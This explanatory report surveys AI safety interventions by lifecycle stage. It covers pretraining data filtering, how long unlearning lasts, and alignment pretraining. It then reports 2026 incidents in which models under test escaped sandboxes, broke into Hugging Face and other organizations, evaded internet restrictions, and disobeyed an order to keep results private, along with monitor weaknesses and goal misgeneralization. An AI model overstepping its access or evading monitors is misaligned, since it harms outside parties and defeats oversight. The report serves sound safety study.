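The researchers first defined the unwanted content, using 24,453 scientific papers and WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that experts wrote on subjects close to weapons work, such as virology. The questions are fairly harmless, so a good score is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

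Next they classified the training data. A language model picked out 6,178 technical terms from the papers, and a program searched about 410 million web documents for them. They kept documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total.

O'Brien and colleagues tried two ways of handling the flagged documents. The strong filter discarded them all, removing 8.42% of the documents for pretraining and 9.36% of those for a short final phase with higher-quality text. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that a small neural network classified as harmless, and discarded only 4.96%. The researchers replaced the discarded documents with other text so that every model trained on the same 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

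The keyword list is crude and includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". In a trial, it caught 98% of the target documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Target documents made up over a third of the documents in that trial and are surely much rarer on the web, so most of what the strong filter removed was probably harmless.

They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them. WMDP-Bio is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a version that doesn't show the model the options and instead measures which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability.

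| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology proxy, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 25% |
| Biology proxy, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% | – |

The filtered models do no better than guessing when the answer options are hidden, but they still beat chance when the options are shown. Either some knowledge got through the filter or the models are good at eliminating wrong answers. Filtering hardly changed their general ability.

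These scores alone would not justify the effort of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Circuit breaking did slightly better when the answer options were shown and slightly worse when they were hidden, and it can be applied to a model that has already been trained.

Filtering added at most 0.83% to the computation for a training run, but it occupied 80 specialized chips for about a day and a half. That is 2,880 chip-hours, compared with roughly 15,600 for training one model. The chips may have been idle for much of that time, because the keyword search runs on ordinary processors. A developer can also reuse the filtered data. Mistakes are more expensive, because a developer who discovers after training that the filter missed something has to pretrain again. The computing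 contract for this project's small models came to $476,000.

### Resistance to further training

The case for filtering depends on whether its effects survive further training. O'Brien and colleagues continued training their models on the papers the filter was meant to exclude, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training better than any of the post-training safeguards they tried. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which Casper co-wrote, describes the advantage as more than tenfold.

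The researchers also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology proxy did not change. A business that trains a model on its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident.

Ten thousand steps is still not much, as O'Brien and colleagues admit. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands. They have more hope that attackers will struggle to find good training material. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and material on real weapons would presumably be harder to assemble. If so, filtering protects mainly against people who lack expert help, and much less against a well-funded program with its own biologists.

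In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a filter that could delete individual tokens from an otherwise useful document. They chose a safer subject, trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on the other subjects. It predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents instead gave a fraction of about one thirtieth. The one seven-thousandth figure seems to involve some extrapolation, because the models they trained spanned only about two orders of magnitude in computation.

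Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger ones. They also report that their filtered models were ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the evidence for this kind of durability. They reexamined the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. Two sets of weights can give identical answers yet learn at different speeds. By changing the form of the weights, with little compute and no extra training, Rosati and colleagues got the filtered model to relearn about as fast as the unfiltered one. They also slowed the unfiltered model until it looked more resistant than the filtered one.

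Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to make a model resistant to tampering. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because it lasted fewer than 300 steps, with three runs per setting, whereas the original claim concerned 10,000 steps. But they also prove mathematically that the absence of information from a model doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning, so a developer can't certify a model as safe to release just by showing that the filter worked.

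### How long unlearning lasts

Unlearning would be much more convenient than filtering because a developer can apply it to a finished model. But the effects of even the best techniques that Casper and Mindermann found don't last long under hostile retraining, and other research from 2026 gives no more reason for optimism.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines six defenses against malicious fine-tuning and explains why they erode as training continues. The attacker decides how long to train, so a test that stops early can make a weak defense look strong. For two well-known defenses, repeating the attack with another random seed or different training data overturned the original conclusions. A published number of steps may therefore depend as much on when the testers stopped as on the strength of the defense. The same applies to the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, since nobody knows what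 a much longer attack would do.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces a method and acknowledges that, like earlier ones, it doesn't resist full fine-tuning. Applying the same correction again afterward can restore much of the effect. That could help a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, but it doesn't help with a copy on someone else's computer, because the person who removed the safeguard has no reason to restore it.

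### Ignorance and good behavior

Filtering also fails when the prompt supplies the missing information, which is much simpler than retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and gave the models each summary along with its question. The filtered models answered well because they could still use information in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool could make up for much of what the filter had removed. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defenses tested withstood supplied text combined with fine-tuning.

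This weakness may matter less than it appears, since a person who can find the right paper can also read it without a model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could even make use of it, by keeping its model ignorant of sensitive biology and giving only vetted scientists access to a database on the subject.

They also mixed deliberately wrong biology into the final training phase, expecting this to make the correct facts harder to learn later. It gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and in several tests the models scored higher on the proxy than before. The researchers suspect that the false text sounded enough like biology to help the models guess.

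Filtering meant to change how a model behaves can backfire. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) scored web text from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. After ordinary safety training and then fine-tuning on harmless math problems, the model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the model trained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%.

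Maini and colleagues think that a model never trained on harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. They got better results by rewriting the text. For example, they turned a page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. Adding rewritten text lowered the rate to 33.6%. Examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and educational passages about why certain acts are wrong lowered it to 20%.

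They reached about 8% by also marking harmful passages with a warning tag during pretraining. As the model writes, a program in the surrounding software drops candidate sentences that seem likely to lead to the tag. A person who downloads the weights doesn't have to use this program.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a later study of the same approach, also found that safety from pretraining largely survived fine-tuning. But the resulting model was less useful than one with ordinary safety post-training, whereas Maini and colleagues had reported no loss on standard benchmarks. The study calls it prohibitively expensive to repeat the process for every new model, and looks for ways to transfer the safety from a small model to others.

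O'Brien and colleagues propose that removing text works for biology but backfires for harmful requests because the first depends on knowledge and the second on propensities. Technical facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of them, but a model needs no special facts to be willing to insult people or go along with a bad request. When they tested two models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered one was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning and much easier to mislead with a prompt full of bad examples.

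This explanation fits the evidence so far, though that evidence comes from small models. It also fits Rathi and Radford's finding that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, despite having less medical knowledge. A model can evidently recognize a subject without having much knowledge of it.

### Stories about AI

Pretraining data also contains a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on systems that deceive their makers. A model trained to act as an AI assistant might learn the role from this writing. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. The first was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. For the second, they removed most text about AI, which affected 9.3% of the pretraining documents. For the other two, they kept that text and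 added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed an AI behaving badly under pressure for one model and well for the other.

They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own values. Some scenarios came from articles and resembled the synthetic documents. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents, to check whether the models had merely learned the answers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

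| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker, since they raised the rate by only six points on the article scenarios and had no effect on the other scenarios.

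All four models then went through the same post-training, and the effect of pretraining persisted. With a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article scenarios, against 9% for the model with good examples. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for post-training to target, which would agree with what Maini and colleagues found.

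It is uncertain how far this carries over to commercial models. The post-training was simple, and its safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, whereas the scenarios were about deception and power, so a company that trained directly against deception might erase the difference. The models were also too weak for realistic tests with tools, and each kind of training ran only once. Good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, the kind of spillover seen in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. No independent group appears to have repeated the main experiment.

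Adding good examples also lowered scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points on average, but two of the tests fell by 11 points each when the examples ran through the whole of pretraining. Adding them only in the last 1% of training avoided most of those losses and worked nearly as well, with 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the examples ran throughout. A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model, which isn't possible with a filter for dangerous facts.

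### The same safeguards after release

Publishing a model's weights changes how useful each of these methods is. A company that runs its own model can make up for a weak data filter with other safeguards and fix the product for everyone the same day. A developer who has published the weights can't recall the copies, and only the safeguards in the model itself remain. Refusal training may not survive even harmless fine-tuning, and unlearning lasts a little longer. Protection then depends largely on data filtering and whatever defenses society has outside the model.

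The evidence for filtering is narrow for a method relied on so heavily. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists several open questions, including whether filtering works across languages and whether models can develop dangerous abilities from harmless text. Hacking is especially hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. This may be why the Singapore index doesn't recommend data filters against cyberattacks.

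Company practice is also hard to judge. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or whether it worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific. Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text, and left filters for individual harms to future models. Most of their other safety work took place in post-training. A map that recorded only whether a developer filters its data would put Beam in the same cell as *Deep Ignorance*, although their filters targeted different risks.

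### Where to put filtering on a map

Filtering is usually labeled a pretraining method, which correctly describes when the filter acts. The label also helps developers by showing that they can use the method only early in a model's development. A developer who finds during testing that a model contains too much information about pathogens can choose between an expensive new pretraining run and a safeguard that probably won't last.

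The evidence about whether filtering works comes from later stages. O'Brien and colleagues could judge their filter only by testing the finished model, and their most important test imitated what a stranger might do to it after release. A funder who paid for better filters but not those tests wouldn't know whether the filters gave any protection. The benefit also comes mostly after release, and it depends on whether the weights are public and whether the model can search for information it lacks.

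For these reasons, an entry for "data filtering" should at least name the risk the filtering is meant to address and the kind of release it is meant for. Removing virology papers from an open-weight model's training data and adding stories about honest AI to a commercial chatbot's training data are both pretraining interventions, but they address different failures, and a test of one provides little evidence about the other.

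## Harm before release: the incidents of 2026

Most of the methods described so far prepare a model for use by people outside the company. They are designed on the assumption that real-world harm, if any, follows deployment. That assumption failed several times in 2026, when models still in training or testing got into computers belonging to somebody else.

In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training evaded its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

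The table is based on the developers' own accounts in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the OpenAI statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

| Incident | Stage | Party affected | Missing safeguard, according to the developer |
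|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Testing | Hugging Face; a customer of the cloud company Modal | The monitors and other protections that OpenAI used elsewhere |
| Anthropic's report, July | Testing, in an outside tester's environment | Three organizations | Any further layer behind the configuration of the test environment |
| Training run, September | Post-training | The operator of a public chatbot | Network restrictions without a gap |

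The damage varied a lot. The agents took credentials and some private data from Hugging Face, while the September agent mainly sought help with a search task. There were many more incidents. By late October, OpenAI had informed over 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), though some of that activity may have involved released models.

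Models also caused problems during internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model for long tasks had failed in ways its pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company had paused staff access until it had added safeguards. As an example of the failures, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that the model published its benchmark results online after OpenAI had told it to keep them private. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new airplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

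### The least protected stage

To find out how dangerous a model is, testers have to remove some of its protections, because they learn little about its skill if it refuses to attack anything. Both companies ran these tests with reduced safeguards, so they relied mainly on the isolation of the test environment to prevent harm. Anthropic's environment wasn't isolated, because somebody had left internet access open by mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor had wanted testers to build the strongest hacking tool they could around a model. That is still good advice for measuring the danger, but it also makes the test more dangerous.

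Both companies had taken some precautions against harm before release. OpenAI considered internal deployment and reinforcement learning (the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores) the riskiest stages, so it concentrated its monitoring there. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and it monitored its internal coding agents. It later wrote that this work had not covered evaluations, especially third-party ones.

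A simple grid showing which stages had monitoring would have revealed this gap at both companies. But most maps of AI safety treat testing as a safeguard, so their readers have little reason to check whether testing itself has safeguards.

OpenAI has estimated how much the missing protections would have helped. In a test, adding the ChatGPT product's system prompt and surrounding software reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both figures are probably optimistic, because OpenAI ran the tests itself after the incident and had already used what it learned to improve the monitors.

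A monitor also suits a test better than a cautious system prompt, which may hide the ability that the testers want to measure. The monitor intervenes only when the model does something forbidden.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how serious this was, and testing resumed after repairs. The behavior first appeared in training and the harm came during testing, so filing the incident under only one of those stages leaves out part of the explanation.

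Anthropic took longer to notice its own incidents. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar notes that the earliest one happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started checking its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the problem. That may be too strong, but Anthropic says that for most evaluations it reviewed only a sample of transcripts, and only afterward.

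Anthropic wrote in a later assessment that its pre-release audits had also given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test that gives the model a hacking task with no permitted solution, to see whether the model stops or looks elsewhere for a solution.

"Before release" is slightly misleading, because developers and outsiders keep testing models after release. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic was also providing that model to some outside partners. In all these cases, the protections of an ordinary public product weren't running.

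The same can happen with ordinary chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025 but didn't apply them to its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Recording only that Anthropic's models had such filters would have missed this gap.

### Where the maps would put these incidents

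The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* would place these incidents in different lifecycle stages. The September incident belongs under fine-tuning. The July attack could go under fine-tuning or system integration, the two stages that include testing. The model that published its results belongs under deployment, which includes internal use. In the later four-layer diagram, the training layer includes better data and human feedback, but nothing that confines a model during training. Sandboxing is in the deployment layer.

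Batzolis and colleagues at least have separate stages for evaluation and red-teaming. But they draw the boundaries between stages by who could attack the system, and here the attacker was the system being tested.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus limits control to the period after deployment, so live monitoring of a training run does not clearly fit any of its categories. It places visibility of internal deployment under societal resilience, with other ecosystem monitoring that helps outsiders hold companies to account. For a government, unreleased models are one more outside development to track.

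The events of July give this choice some support. OpenAI found the Hugging Face attack through an alert from its security monitoring, but only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Anthropic then looked for similar incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found some that its own monitoring had missed.

Internal deployment is listed under resilience, with watermarks and methods for tracing models, so the engineers who could prevent the harm won't find it when they consult the chapter on development for advice about training runs. A government that knows which models a company uses internally still can't stop an agent during an attack. The company itself needs isolation, live monitoring and the authority to end a run. Listing internal deployment under both control and resilience would solve most of this problem.

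### Pauses and earlier safeguards

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI introduced for training and testing. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The system adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

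Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then asked outside testers to adopt new rules:

- Check the isolation of the environment before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision.
- Make sure that each task has a solution.
- Tell the model what it may not do. Anthropic's models had heard that they had no internet access when they did, which may have led them to treat real systems as simulated.
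- Monitor the test continuously and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

Good evidence supports the rule about solvable tasks. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves during the incident.

OpenAI's new procedures still fell well short in the September incident. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff took another two and a half hours to stop it by hand. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company also built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, without relying on each project to provide its own off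 switch.

Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Three weeks later, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. The pauses show that OpenAI will accept delays for safety, but outsiders can't yet tell how much safer the new systems are.

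According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incidents.

In November OpenAI, the company behind the largest of these incidents, published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which is in effect its own map by stage and layer. It treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. During research, which includes training and testing, OpenAI depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it isn't yet sure how the model will behave. Once employees connect the model to the internet, Slack and the company's code, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment. The importance of a layer can therefore change from one stage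 to the next, which a checkmark in a grid doesn't show.

### A safety case for a training run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Developers usually think of it as support for a release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses a broader definition that also covers whether a system is safe enough to train or otherwise develop.

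On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases of the second kind. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes their three parts as alignment training, containment and monitoring. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to pretraining or either kind of deployment.

A case for release concerns a finished model, which testers can examine for as long as the schedule allows. During training the model keeps changing, so evidence about one version may not hold for the next. A case for training therefore has to cover any version the run might produce, including one that is more capable or worse behaved than anyone expected. It also can't assume the model will behave well, because training is still shaping its behavior. The case therefore depends more on containment, and OpenAI wants developers to use intermediate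 versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service the model could access.

The developer also has to show that the training isn't creating the danger, for example by rewarding a model that cheats. Under the guidelines, automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning. For a release, a developer can base its argument on tests of the model without defending every step that led to it.

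A bad training run can also harm other models, because companies use unfinished models to write training data and grade other models' answers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace these uses, so they can undo the effects if the model turns out to be misaligned. OpenAI also wants each safety case reviewed by several senior managers, any of whom could veto the run, and an automatic pause whenever nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

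A safety case for training doesn't need to show that the model resists jailbreak attempts by millions of people or treats vulnerable users well, as long as very few people have access to it.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. It already had a safety case for the run that went wrong in September. In it, OpenAI assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, which was false, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI added that the training had correctly penalized the behavior, so the agent had evaded the restrictions in spite of it. The safety case helped the company identify what had failed, but it would have been more useful if somebody had found the gap before the run started.

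Outsiders are now checking some of these claims. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors to examine its models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing six people in the company for four months to investigate, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but objected that they have less access than employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September.

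### Legal duties before release

Legal duties still seem to depend mostly on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets emerging requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, OpenAI's processes for assessing and reducing the most serious risks apply to the models it has deployed externally. They apply internally only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

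The framework uses one term, "systemic risk", for the risks under both laws, so it doesn't separate what California requires for internal use from what the EU requires. It is also one company's interpretation, and companies have an interest in reading their duties narrowly. Under this interpretation, the Hugging Face attack plausibly falls within the exception for internal models, since the agents evaded the controls on them. The September agent also evaded its controls, but OpenAI was still training it, and it isn't clear that a training run counts as internal deployment.

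OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which is voluntary, applies earlier. It requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well, even if the company never plans to release it. This rule is awkwardly circular because a developer finds out whether a model is Critical partly by testing it with reduced safeguards, and a test of that kind led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI determined only on 7 August, after the attack, that Astra, its next major model, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities.

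Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a different trigger. As InfoCom reported on 1 December, they want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit. They would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer can calculate it during training without giving the model any tools, which would avoid much of the circularity. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

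## Goal misgeneralization: a failure with no single stage

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, although the behavior behind it had first appeared in training. Goal misgeneralization is even harder to assign to a stage. It occurs when a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, even though its training feedback was correct. The data, training run, tests and deployment all contribute, and each may look fine to the people responsible for it.

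### Three kinds of failure

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defined the failure for agents that learn by trying actions and receiving rewards. Suppose developers train an agent to maximize a reward R, and then its surroundings change. The agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of R because it still acts capably but appears to maximize a different reward, R′.

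It is hard to define precisely when an agent "appears" to pursue a goal. Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path: it is heading for some goal, or it is following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. They tested this on paths they had constructed on a small grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong goal was goal-directed, and only 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in their main experiment they guessed the agent's goal from its behavior and then tested the guess.

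*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition to any learning system and required that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation. A system counts as capable if a little fine-tuning or a better prompt would get it to do the task. This requirement separates goal misgeneralization from failures in which the system has lost the competence to do the task.

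In one example, an agent in a simulated landscape has to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training it often had a partner bot that visited them in that order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following, even though it received, and could observe, a penalty at each wrong sphere. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck.

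| Failure | Training feedback | Skill in the new situation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly specified reward | Wrong | Intact | The cleaning robot switches off its own vision |
| Loss of competence | Correct | Lost | The agent with the upside-down view gets stuck |
| Goal misgeneralization | Correct but ambiguous | Intact | The agent follows the bot that takes a wrong order |

An agent's score on the original reward helps distinguish a wrongly specified reward from a misgeneralized goal. The cleaning robot scores well because its designers' reward favors switching off the camera, while the agent that follows the wrong bot scores badly.

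It also scores worse than an incompetent agent would. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, while following the bot led to large negative scores. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) concludes from cases like this that a better model of its surroundings normally makes an agent more reliable, but if the agent's estimate of what is rewarding is biased, better planning may only take it to the wrong goal more efficiently.

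Real cases can be hard to classify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization. If the training had included few harmful questions, "give an informative answer" would have fit the feedback as well as "give an informative answer to harmless questions". But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent. The diagnosis matters because a developer would address goal misgeneralization by adding harmful questions to the training, but would address wrong feedback by rewriting the raters' instructions.

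### The coin at the end of the level

The classic demonstration uses a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin and none for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the monsters and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin.

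Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. An untrained program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The agent's lead of 3.6 percentage points may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. These figures aren't comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

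Shah and colleagues checked another way, by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had evidently been hitting the coin by accident.

The agent's behavior could also be explained by a goal of reaching the wall rather than going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall the agent could pass through. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions just before the wall. The part that chose actions and the part that predicted reward had apparently learned different goals, both of them wrong.

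When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents were much more likely to go for it, and more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by varying the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, after which their agent could find it anywhere.

It isn't always so easy. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. They then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger area around that corner. The agent improved, but it kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

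These experiments show that the failure can happen in small artificial worlds, but not how often it happens elsewhere. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### From ambiguous data to a wrong flight

The failure begins with data that fit more than one goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. Alice's true preferences score each flight at −1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her choices and happens to find +1 for cost, −5 for stops and +2 for night flights, which would mean she enjoys expensive night flights.

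The first three rows below are one of the two choices it learned from. The last two are an invented later search.

| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Past: cost 7, nonstop, night | **−10** | **9** |
| Past: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: cost 3, nonstop, day | **−3** | 3 |
| New: cost 8, nonstop, night | −11 | **10** |

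Both sets of weights agree on both choices in the training data, but in the new search, the assistant picks the flight that Alice would like less. The training data was labeled correctly, but her only nonstop options in it happened to be at night and were never the cheapest.

The agent then learns one of the goals that fit. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favor goals that are simpler to learn or that provide more frequent signs of progress. "Go right" has both advantages over "find the coin". But nobody can reliably predict which goal an agent will learn. The same team trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in training had indicated whether color or shape mattered.

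Testing misses the problem if the tests resemble the training. A CoinRun developer could test the agent on thousands of unseen levels and get excellent results, because the coin would be at the right-hand end of every one. More tests of that kind would only make the developer more confident. The problem becomes visible when somebody uses the agent on levels where the coin is elsewhere, and even then the agent doesn't crash or behave erratically.

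That order of events resembles a lifecycle, but training and deployment can also be a single stage. Shah and colleagues had an agent chop trees in a world where trees grow back more slowly when few remain, and the agent learned continuously throughout. At first it was so clumsy that chopping as fast as possible and chopping sustainably both required it to get better at chopping. Its own progress then changed the conditions. Once it was good enough, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned restraint.

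The failure can even occur within a single prompt. The researchers gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which it had to ask the user for the values of two unknowns and then do a sum. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples had contained questions, so they also fitted the rule "ask something first". On a map of lifecycle stages, this failure would probably fall under deployment, because the model's weights never changed.

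### What developers can do at each point

There is something to try at every stage.

| Point | Intervention | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Vary conditions that would otherwise stay the same | Cover changes that nobody thought of |
| Training | Keep several possible goals and ask a person when they disagree | Avoid constant questions if every goal has to agree |
| Testing | Change the conditions on purpose; study the model's internals | Guarantee that the tests include the change that matters |
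| Deployment | Let the system ask for help; monitor its behavior | Prevent the first mistakes, if the system sees no reason to ask |
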